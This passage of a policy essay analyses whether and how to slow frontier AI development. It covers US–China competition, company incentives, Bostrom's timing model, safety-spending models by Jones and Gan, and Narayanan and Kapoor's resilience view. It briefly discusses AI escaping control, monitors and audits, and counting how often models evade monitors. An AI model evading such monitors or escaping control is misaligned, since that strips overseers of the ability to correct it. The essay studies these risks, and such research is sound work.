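The usual objection is that American rules would bind only American companies. On this view, if the US slowed down, China would gain military and economic power, and AI would still reach dangerous levels under a government with less regard for freedom. Amodei used to make this argument about slowing in general, predicting that authoritarian countries would continue if companies in democracies slowed down. He now thinks the US is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, provided it keeps tight controls on chip exports.

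In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri rejects the idea that a country becomes safer by giving up AI regulation. He argues that a technological lead does not last, and points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Deregulation, in his view, weakens national security by spreading tools for propaganda and biological weapons and by encouraging uncontrollable AI.

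The argument about innovation doesn't help the case for pacing, because a rule designed to slow AI research can hardly be defended as a way to speed it up. The shrinking gap supports both sides. It means that a country gains little by sacrificing safety for a lead, but also that a country with a small lead can't slow down for long before others overtake it. The security argument is the strongest of the three, since an AI that nobody can control is dangerous to the US even if an American company built it. But it applies only to rules that reduce that danger, and only if China's progress doesn't produce the same danger anyway.

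The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are 4–8 months ahead of China's, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because it would have less to copy. This implies that without new American work to copy, China would advance at between a third and two thirds of the current speed. If the US slowed to half speed, China might therefore fall further behind or gradually catch up, depending on which end of the range is right. Catching up is more likely than these figures suggest, because China could still copy some new American work.

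Domestic rules can probably delay frontier development by about a year at most. The AI Futures Project thinks the extra time would reduce the risk substantially if companies used it well, and that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. That depends on the US noticing China's progress in time, which is difficult when the progress comes from secret algorithms. The group also hopes that China would adopt similar rules, or that experience with domestic rules would make an international agreement easier later.

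Better security could ease the tradeoff between slowing down and staying ahead of China. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign state, so if they race to build a superhuman AI, China might steal it almost immediately. If companies used a slowdown to protect their models, the US might end up with a larger lead when it matters most. This argument supports pacing only when it is combined with strict security rules.

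Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress prefer measures that would be useful whether or not the US later decides to slow down. Their paper with colleagues, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, finds some empirical support for the claim that AI research is rapidly becoming automated. Its recommendations include developing risk guidelines with China, preparing ways to verify an agreement, and making sure that companies can build data centres in America. These measures do not reduce the US lead, but they provide no extra time unless governments later use what they have prepared.

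### The companies' own interests

Companies that propose limits on their industry may gain from them. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, accepts that Amodei may be sincere, but notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was leading the race when it called for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company must slow down equally, the leader is more likely to stay ahead. A rule that sends 70% of compute to paying customers would also suit a company under pressure to show a profit, because its rivals would have to cut their research spending at the same time.

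Competitors that agree to slow down together also risk breaking antitrust law, which bans many agreements to limit competition. The companies want an exemption for safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls this request a ruse and proposes its own structure for safety talks until the government takes charge. If Congress set the limits, the companies would not have to negotiate them in private.

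Karpf's other complaint is that outside evaluators have little power. Amodei compares them with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish the banks. Amodei's November proposals partly meet this criticism by making evaluators a legal requirement. Mowshowitz also supports Amodei's positions that states should remain free to pass stronger laws and that companies that follow the rules should still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Both policies would cost Anthropic money and are hard to explain as attempts to protect its lead.

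The companies' motives matter most where outsiders have to trust what the companies report or promise, such as a loss measured on private code or a pledge to respect a limit, and much less for a rule that auditors can check and a court can enforce. Amodei's critics and supporters can therefore judge Anthropic by whether it still backs such a rule once Congress proposes specific penalties.

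## What waiting costs: Bostrom's model of when to build superintelligence

Rules that slow AI also postpone whatever good it would do. Most supporters of a slowdown admit this, but few measure the loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced many readers to the dangers of AI, tries to measure it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He asks which launch date would give people now alive the longest and best lives they can expect. About 170,000 people die every day, and a safe superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

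Bostrom counts only people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. On this view, extinction is terrible because it would kill eight billion people, but it is no worse for preventing future generations from being born.

### The break-even risk

In the simplest version of the model, humanity either launches superintelligence now or never does. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If $x$ is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

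$$(1-x)\times 1400 > 40, \quad\text{or}\quad x < 1-\frac{40}{1400} \approx 97.1\%$$

The general version uses the yearly risk of death before and after a successful launch, $m_0$ and $m_1$, and the quality of life before and after, $q_0$ and $q_1$:

$$x < 1-\frac{q_0\,m_1}{q_1\,m_0}$$

If life after superintelligence were twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, with no gain in quality, the break-even risk would fall to 33.3%.

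Irving's 50% is far below 97%, but this version of the model only compares launching now with never launching, so it doesn't evaluate the pause Irving wants. Few people propose never launching, and Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to want superintelligence eventually.

### How long to wait

The next version lets the launch happen $t$ years from now. Let $p_0$ be the chance that a launch today would kill everyone, and suppose safety work removes a fraction $g$ of the remaining risk each year. With $r=-\ln(1-g)$, the risk at time $t$ is $p_0e^{-rt}$. The average person's expected remaining years are

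$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\left(1-p_0e^{-rt}\right)\frac{1}{m_1}$$

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies three things: the chance of surviving until the launch, the chance that it goes well, and the 1,400 years that follow. The best launch date is

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or today, if this is negative. In other words, people should wait until the risk has fallen to $(m_0-m_1)/(m_0+r)$.

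Suppose launching superintelligence today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, and safety work cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year. Under the formula, the best time to launch is in 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The average person could then expect to live about 910 more years, compared with 700 if the launch is today and 40 if it never happens. About a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

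In Bostrom's model, if safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year, the best choice at a starting risk of 50% is to launch today, because the deaths during a delay outweigh the reduction in risk. At a starting risk of 99%, the best choice is to wait 35.5 years, or never to launch if there is no progress at all. Someone as pessimistic as Yudkowsky and Soares could therefore use the model to defend a halt of several decades.

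The model's death rate is too high for a short wait. With a life expectancy of 40 years and a constant risk of death, 2.5% of people die each year. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.75% of the world's population a year, the same figure Carlsmith uses. The actual rate is lower because most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. With 0.75% in place of 2.5%, the best delay in the example rises from 9.4 years to about 20. The right answer is somewhere in between, because today's population would grow older during the wait and die at a higher rate.

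### Impatience, better lives and aversion to risk

Bostrom then considers people who care less about years that are further away. If they discount the future by 3% a year, 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life now, and the 40 years they already expect to live are worth about 18. The break-even risk in the choice between building superintelligence now and never building it falls from 97% to 44%, which is below Irving's estimate.

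If life after the launch is also twice as good, the break-even risk rises to 72%. Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so Bostrom counts each extra year as worth a little less than the one before, using a type of curve also common in economists' social-welfare models. With a typical curvature from health economics, the break-even risk is about 61%.

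The table gives the best delay for a starting risk of 50%. Each column from the third onwards adds an assumption to the column before it.

| Share of risk removed each year | Years of life only | 3% discount | Life twice as good | Aversion to risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Never | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | 29.1 years | Launch now | 4.4 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
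| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 3.6 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.6 years |

Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the best date without overturning the basic result. This is true if safety work removes at least 10% of the risk each year. If it removes 1% or less, the best choice can be to build now, decades from now or never, depending on preferences on which reasonable people differ. Nobody has measured this rate. People who can't settle on a figure may prefer a rule such as minimax regret, which doesn't require probabilities.

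The starting risk matters just as much. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, launching immediately is best in the last column's model unless safety progress is much faster than 10% a year. Irving's 50% is also only a stand-in for the starting risk, because it describes how AI development will probably go, not what would happen if someone launched a superintelligence today. Bostrom's $p_0$ is the chance that everyone dies. Lifland's estimates for AI 2040 are of takeover, which some people might survive, so anyone using them for $p_0$ would have to lower them first.

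### Hurry first, pause late

In the model so far, safety work always proceeds at the same rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once developers have a system they could launch, because researchers can then test that system, adjust it and use it as an assistant. Progress would slow again once researchers had made the easy discoveries.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, such a system is five years away, and safety work removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for three and a half months and 25% a year for the following year, before the rate drops back to 5% and eventually 2%. A starting risk of 50% falls to 39% by the time the system is ready. The best choice under the model is then to pause for about 16 months, which cuts the risk to 20%. At the earlier rate, 16 months of safety work would have removed only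 about 6% of the remaining risk.

If people can also speed up development, the best policy in the model is to build the system at once and then pause for the same 16 months. Superintelligence arrives five years sooner, and the chance that it kills everyone is 26% instead of 20%. Bostrom sums up this policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the starting risk is 80%, hurrying is no longer the best policy in this scenario.

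The case for hurrying assumes that the late burst of progress doesn't depend on earlier work. If researchers need those five years to develop their tests, they will make less progress during the pause. The plan also requires that someone can stop for 16 months at the end. That is longer than the lead over China that Amodei claims for American companies, so even if all of them stopped together, China could catch up before the pause was over. Bostrom says that any lead is a few months, which makes his advice to hurry hard to follow safely without an agreement to stop.

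In another version of the model, nobody knows the starting risk, and researchers run a test each time they have reduced it by a fifth. A system with a 30% chance of killing everyone fails the test 30% of the time. The best plan is then a pause that ends sooner if the tests go well. In the five-year scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In some other scenarios, testing shortens the pause. Bostrom adds that tests are valuable only if the people in charge act on the results.

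Bostrom considers a pause by a leading developer relatively attractive, because it needs no enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last too long, and an exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. An international ban might avoid that shift, but he thinks it is the most likely of these options to become permanent. He sees some promise in a limited deal in which the US and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

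Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Some are familiar from the 2023 debate. Among the less familiar ones, a pause could cause a recession that makes people more hostile to one another, or prolong dangers from existing AI that a better system would have helped to contain. He calls these outcomes "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell from the list whether a pause would do more harm than good.

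### The assumed life extension

Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the case for accepting high risks depends heavily on this figure. If the gain were only 20 years, the best delay in the basic example would double to 19.5 years. With a 3% discount rate as well, the break-even risk in a choice between launching now and never launching would be just 15%, unless life also became much better.

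A related objection is that medicine may not need superintelligence. If the narrow medical AI that MIRI's halt would still allow slowed ageing, far fewer people would die during the wait. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might be best to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since no more people would die during that wait than would die now during a delay of less than ten years.

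He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it would change his conclusion more than most of the assumptions he varies. He does argue that AI systems just short of superintelligence are unlikely to reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and take years to reach most patients. The same delays might follow the launch of a superintelligence, but they would hardly affect the best launch date because they would postpone the benefits of both early and late launches.

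### Risk without consent

Nobody could opt out of a launch the way a heart patient can refuse surgery. People also differ widely from the average. In the basic example, the best wait under Bostrom's formula is about four months for someone with 10 years left to live and almost 13 years for someone with 60. He acknowledges this conflict and thinks that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier date, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose. He rejects the opposing view that life beyond about 70 adds little, partly because in one study most hospital patients over 80 would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

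Scientists have hesitated more before imposing far smaller risks on the public. Ronak Mehta recalls in *Ronak_Mehta's Shortform* (2025) that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly wanted the first atomic bomb to go ahead only if the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below about three in a million. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, later denied that such a limit existed. When people feared that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, the upper bound offered as reassurance was a 1 in 50 million chance, and the physicist Adrian Kent objected that even this amounted to 120 expected deaths.

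The collider comparison is somewhat unfair to Bostrom, because a collider offers very little to the people it endangers, while superintelligence might save their lives. People who would die during a halt have not agreed to the halt either. But most moral views treat killing someone as worse than failing to save them, and Bostrom's model counts the two as equal. The model also lets a large benefit to some people outweigh the deaths of others who would have refused the gamble.

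### Leaving out future generations

If future people count, delay does much less harm, because new generations replace those who die of old age. The main danger of waiting is then that some other catastrophe ends humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce the total risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and tends to increase it otherwise.

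Carlsmith puts the other risks at about 0.1% a year. If that figure replaces the 2.5% death rate in the basic example, and the only aim is to maximise humanity's chance of reaching a safe superintelligence, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to about 38, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to just under 1%. Binder had already warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole (*A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, 2021).

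*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and the preface to the online version advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. In the comments under the paper, a reply that appears to be Bostrom's says he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct or the one he endorses overall. In 2003 he showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future people count and the delay makes extinction less likely. According to the preface, he had planned to include that perspective in the new paper too.

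In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström (2026) nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent under present circumstances. Bostrom's disclaimers and slogan are both clear, but a reader who remembers only the slogan will think he advises hurrying.

### Would a pause ever end?

Bostrom worries that a brief moratorium could become a permanent ban. People might postpone the launch each time the date approached. Even without such procrastination, the people in charge might always be healthy and not very old, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned about a world in which one country or international body controls the decision.

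Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026). She puts a low probability on a stop lasting extremely long, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to refusing to let anyone put out the fire you are in, in case you can never get warm again. She also thinks people who insist on deciding now trust their future selves too little. She expects too much regulation to do minuscule harm compared with too little, and thinks badly designed rules would often just slow AI down, which she considers the less harmful mistake.

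The opposite view appeared three weeks later on the forum LessWrong. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on improving chips and growing investment. Because investors are easily frightened, a pause would probably end the boom, and restarting it would be difficult. In wolajacy's view, never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

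The essay gives a good reason to expect a pause to last longer than planned, but a weaker one to expect it to last forever. Even on the essay's account, chips would keep improving if investment collapsed, so developers would need less money each year to reach the same level. Better algorithms would reduce the cost further unless the pause also banned research on them. Still, on Bostrom's assumptions, a long delay would do serious harm even if it eventually ended. In the basic example, waiting 28 years is about as bad for people now alive as launching superintelligence today with a 50% risk.

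Bostrom's model can also show how likely a permanent ban would have to be before waiting was no longer worthwhile. The table assumes that a pause either ends on the best date or never ends and, as before, that safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year.

| Risk of launching today | Best delay | Expected years if launched today | Expected years with best delay | Chance of a permanent ban that cancels the gain |
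|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | 1,120 | 1,121 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 700 | 910 | 24% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 280 | 818 | 69% |

At a 20% risk, waiting gains so little that even a tiny chance of a permanent ban outweighs the benefit, and the essay's conclusion follows. At a 50% risk, Grace's argument requires only that the chance of a permanent ban be below about one in four. Her claim that over-regulation does almost no harm by comparison is easier to defend if future generations count. In that case, even if a permanent ban is as bad as extinction, a pause of the best length at a 50% starting risk is worth trying unless the chance that it never ends is above 48%. But that pause would last about 38 years, which leaves far more time for postponing to become a habit.

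## Economic models of safety spending and slower development

Bostrom's model takes the pace of safety work as given and calculates how long people should wait. Governments can also pay to speed up safety work, and then they must decide how much to spend and whether the money does more good than delay. The economists Charles Jones of Stanford and Li Gan of Texas A&M have modeled these choices.

### Growth against extinction

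Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published in 2024, asks how much risk of extinction faster growth could justify. Suppose AI raises economic growth to $g$ a year but brings a yearly chance $\delta$ of killing everyone. If a year of life is worth $v$ times a year's consumption, another year of using AI is worthwhile as long as

$$\delta v < g$$

Jones puts $v$ at about 6 for the average American. With 10% growth, society should therefore go ahead if the yearly risk is 1%, but stop at once if it is 2%, because 6 × 2% is more than 10%.

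As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so eventually even a 1% risk is too high. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should run the AI for 40 years, multiplying consumption by 55 and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls somewhat faster, as economists often assume, society should stop after 4.5 years, with 57% more consumption and a 4% risk.

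In another version of the model, all the risk comes when society adopts AI. On the faster-falling curve, 10% growth justifies a risk of at most 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halved death rates, the same growth would justify a risk of up to 29%. Bostrom's results also depend largely on longer lives.

Jones notes that these models leave out safety spending and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, a forum post on the paper, Tom Houlden (2024) added a pause to the model. In August 2025 Houlden reported that a coding error had hidden cases in which the best policy includes a pause.

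### How much to spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be built and estimates how much safety is worth. He uses the value of a statistical life, which measures how people trade money against small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay \$100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay \$10 million to prevent one expected death. US agencies use figures of about \$10 million or more. At that value, removing a 1% risk of extinction is worth \$100,000 to each American, more than a year's GDP per person.

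Let $x$ be spending per person, $\delta(x)$ the chance of extinction at that level of spending, and $V$ the value of a life. People should keep spending until the last dollar buys exactly one dollar's worth of protection:

$$-\delta'(x)\,V = 1$$

Multiplying both sides by $x$ gives the rule in its simplest form:

$$x = \eta\,\delta\,V$$

Here $\eta$ is the effectiveness of spending, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. With a 1% risk and a life worth \$10 million, the best amount to spend is 0.01 × 0.01 × \$10 million, or \$1,000 per person, which is 1.8% of a year's consumption.

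In the full model, Jones assumes that the risk is 1% over ten years and that spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's national income would remove half of that removable part. Under these assumptions, Jones calculates that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the recommended spending averages 8.1% of GDP. It is at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in a third.

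These amounts look too high for the model's own inputs. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years adds up to almost 1.6 years of income per person, but by Jones's calculation, removing *all* the removable risk would be worth only 0.6 years of income. The March 2025 draft appears to measure income over the whole ten-year period but the value of life in single years. If both are measured in years, the first dollar of spending buys about 42 cents' worth of protection, so at these inputs the country should spend nothing.

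With the units matched and Jones's other assumptions unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best amount is about 8% of GDP a year. If people also count one future generation as large as today's population, the best amount is just under 3% even at a 1% risk.

The effectiveness of safety spending matters as much as the size of the risk, and far less is known about it than about the value of life. If spending a year's national income removed 90% of the removable risk instead of half, the first dollar would buy \$1.40 of protection instead of 42 cents. Jones has no data on this percentage and lets it range from 0 to 99% in the simulations. Jones also assumes a curve on which the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth billion. So few people work on AI safety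 today that the first few billion might achieve much more than the curve implies, which would justify some spending even if the risk is low.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

An AI company's safety research needs chips as well as money, and the chips have to come from some other use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares two sources. The company could use fewer chips to serve customers, or fewer for research into new capabilities, which would slow development.

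The starting point is the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month race with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan assumes that the company uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 45% for customers and 5% for safety. At any moment the danger per month, or hazard, is

$$\lambda = (h + k \times \text{speed of progress})\,e^{-S}$$

where $h$ is the danger of having the current models in use, $k$ is the danger of training stronger ones, and $S$ is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total $H$, and the chance of catastrophe is $1-e^{-H}$. At the usual 5% share, a month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

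Gan limits how much customers may lose to 11.5% of the services they would receive during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If the company takes compute only from customers, it can raise the share of its compute used for safety to about 15% throughout, which cuts the risk from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share later, the risk falls to 51%, with no delay to any new model. This works better because early safety work protects everything that follows, and customers lose less while models are weak and compute is scarce.

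Moving compute from capability research to safety removes 25% more hazard than moving the same amount from customers, because safety researchers also get more time before each new model arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models and for the compute that capability research will free up once development is finished.

The cheaper source therefore depends on how much of that compute customers could use. Gan assumes that the value of AI services grows with the square root of the compute behind them. Under the steady 15% plan, customers have 35.2% of compute just before development ends. If they have a share $i_c$ afterwards, the value of their services jumps by

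$$\sqrt{\frac{i_c}{0.352}} - 1$$

When this jump is above 34%, which happens when $i_c$ is above 63.5%, customers lose so much from delay that the company should take the compute from them and keep research at full speed. If customers could use everything research releases, $i_c$ would be 95%, well above the threshold. If they could use none of it, $i_c$ would stay at 45%, and the company should slow its research too.

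### Why slowing down seems to add so little

In Gan's baseline, the best plan that also slows research lowers the risk by at most 0.9 percentage points more than the best plan that takes compute only from customers. The plan that slows research delays AI by only half a month, because the lost services count against the same small budget, so the small difference does not show that a slowdown is hardly worth having. The next table shows the results with larger budgets.

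| Services customers may lose | Risk, compute from customers only | Risk, research also slowed, customers can use freed compute | Risk, research also slowed, customers cannot use it | Longest delay in the last case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% | 0.5 months |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% | 2.3 months |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% | 5.1 months |

The baseline budget is very strict. Services grow quickly in the model because compute doubles every six months, so 11.5% of the services in the first 18 months is only 0.37% of the services over five years. A government that feared a 75% chance of catastrophe would presumably accept a larger loss.

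The results also depend on how much of its compute the company uses for research. If the share is above 64%, each percentage point taken from research causes less delay, and slowing research becomes the better option whatever customers can use. Gan cites Anthropic's accounts, in which paying customers received at most 27% of compute spending in the first half of 2026. The remaining 73% or more includes free users and the company's internal use as well as research. With a 65% research share, slowing research as well can lower the risk by up to 8.5 percentage points instead of 0.9. Estimates of how AI customers respond to prices also suggest that extra services lose value much faster than the square-root assumption implies, which again favours slowing research.

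A full pause changes the risk much more. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses the same scenario to test a one-year pause at the start of the dangerous period.

| Policy | Delay | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | None | 75% |
| More safety research, with compute from customers | None | 51% |
| Pause, with safety research at its usual share | 1 year | 40% |
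| Pause, with capability researchers' compute moved to safety | 1 year | 15% |

In this scenario, time and research compute are worth much more together than either is alone. The pause would still cut the risk to about 31% if half of what researchers learned early no longer applied to the final models. However, the 40% in the third row is an assumption. The AI Futures Project guessed that its proposed ceiling on risk could achieve about that much, and Gan used the same figure for a year's pause. The 8.3% a month and the other reductions in the table all depend on this assumption.

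### Promising both low risk and a short delay

A regulator might want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that no new model will arrive more than a year late, so that China cannot overtake the US. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which, as Gan points out, nobody has measured.

In the scenario, the most advanced model would have a hazard about 57 times the ceiling if researchers had learned nothing about safety. They would have to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Even if the company used all its compute for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months. Development is allowed to take at most 30 months, the original 18 plus a year's delay. So if safety research is less than 17/30, or 57%, as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the hazard ceiling and the 30-month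 limit.

Gan also describes a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. The company does only safety research for a year. It then repeats its original development schedule, which now needs only an eighth of the company's compute because the total has quadrupled, and the rest continues to go to safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers get no AI services for 30 months. If productivity is as high as assumed, a version with 7.5 months of initial safety work reduces customers' loss to about 4% of five years' services.

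The plan has little margin for error. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that the risk under its ceiling was 50% instead of 40%, the fitted productivity would be about 70% of Gan's figure, barely enough for the plan to work. Gan's calculation is a good reason not to promise both a date and a level of risk before anyone has evidence about productivity. A regulator could still set a ceiling without promising a date, or limit the delay without promising a level of risk.

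### What competition does to the result

Both models have a single company that follows the rules. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) has three competing companies, which are equally careful and each choose how much compute to use for capability research. The one that finishes first is more likely to win the market, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three.

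A month's delay costs one company about 2.75% of what it expects to earn: 0.25% because the money comes later and 2.5% because a rival becomes more likely to win. A delay at one company also removes only a third as much hazard as the same delay at all three. The company therefore slows down only if a month's delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least

$$3 \times (0.25\% + 2.5\%) \approx 8.3\%$$

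If all three companies slow down together, none falls behind, and a reduction of 0.25% is enough. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk. Under the common rule that would be best for them jointly, they take 69 months and the risk falls to 6%.

The full improvement takes more than four extra years, and even cutting the risk to 12% takes about three. Delays that long are possible in the model because it has no foreign rivals. If the rule may delay AI by at most a year, the risk is 47%, compared with 15% for the one-year safety pause, partly because the companies here leave safety research at 5% of compute.

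Competition also makes safety funding less effective, because companies speed up when safer development makes speed less dangerous. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but only to 66% once the companies speed up. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan therefore expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

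In Gan's model, if one company nearly stops its capability research, the risk falls by 18 points to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. About 14 of those points come from removing one of three equal sources of danger. The company's rivals also slow down a little, because the danger from their own speed now matters more to them. Alexander worries that the most careful company would stop and leave the race to the others. The model doesn't settle that dispute, because all its companies are equally careful.

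Gan finds one alternative to a shared rule, which is for every company to publish its capability research immediately. None could then get ahead, so in the model they would all choose the slower pace voluntarily. In practice, companies would keep some results secret, and the published results would also help foreign rivals.

Gan chose, rather than measured, how strongly competition drives the race, picking the value that makes the model's companies put half their compute into research. The direction of the effect is plausible on much weaker assumptions, but its size depends on this value.

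### What the models can show without a measurement

The risk levels in these papers largely follow from the guesses that went into them. When Gan changes the assumed risk after a year's pause from 40% to 30% or 50%, the lowest risk under customer-funded safety moves from 51% to 43% or 58%. The result also depends on the assumed starting risk. Gan reports that customer-funded safety would cut a 25% risk to 14%, but this is not separate evidence that the policy works. The total hazard falls by about half from either starting risk because Gan assumes the same productivity for both.

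In Bostrom's main example, safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Gan's figure is 8.3% a month (64% a year), about ten times Bostrom's monthly rate. Whether a gradual slowdown helps depends on this rate. At a tenth of Gan's rate, a small, steady cut in capability research would *raise* the risk, because people would spend longer exposed to dangerous models and learn little in the meantime. A pause at the very start would still help, because the models in use then are much less dangerous.

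Some conclusions depend on fewer assumptions. The 63.5% threshold stays the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 90%, because a higher risk raises the value of safety compute from both sources by the same proportion. People who disagree about the chance of extinction can therefore agree on where the compute should come from, if they agree about customers and research. The conclusion that extra time achieves more when more people and chips are working on safety assumes only that their work reduces the danger.

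The models can also show which measurements would be most useful. Gan compares 13 versions of how safety research might work and looks for a fixed division of compute that does reasonably well in all of them. At the baseline budget, not knowing how productive the research is adds at most 0.15 points of risk. Not knowing whether safety work also speeds up capabilities can add up to 5.9 points, because the company might have been able to do more safety research than it chose to.

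Companies could start measuring now whether safety research also makes models more capable. Auditors could check this in the compute trials that the AI Futures Project wants. Measuring how much the same research lowers the chance of catastrophe is much harder. Researchers can count how often a model evades its monitors before and after a year of safety work, but nobody knows how to convert a fall in that number into a fall in the risk of extinction.

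## Resilience instead of restriction: the challenge from AI as Normal Technology

The models of Bostrom, Jones and Gan all start from a guess at the chance of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think no such guess is good enough to guide governments. They set out an alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their sense of "normal" includes electricity and the internet, so they do not consider AI trivial. They compare policies under two possible futures, one in which AI resembles earlier technologies and one in which it might escape control. They conclude that governments should make society better at withstanding harm and mostly avoid restricting who can build AI.

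### Slow adoption and human control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades, even if the underlying methods improve suddenly. Companies first have to turn a method into products, and people then have to change how they work. Electricity brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after the first central power station, until owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

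Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the answer in the test data.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as two steps, in which capable AI systems gain power and then use it against people's interests. Alignment research concentrates on the second step, but Narayanan and Kapoor would block the first. They accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but argue that people can still limit an AI's power with audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and the security rule that a program gets only the access its task requires. Companies have a commercial reason to use these controls, because AI that makes too many errors is not worth buying.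 An AI that took its instructions disastrously literally would also fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor are also optimistic about competition. They point out that Waymo, the most cautious of four self-driving car companies, did better than Cruise and Uber, which took more risks. They see no straightforward reason for countries to race either, since a country that adopts unsafe AI mostly harms itself, as with nuclear power. That is true of ordinary accidents, but in the game-theory model of Roussel and colleagues, a superintelligence that escapes control harms both countries, so each suffers only part of the harm from its own recklessness. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although military advantage is a large part of why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect states to cheat on a moratorium.

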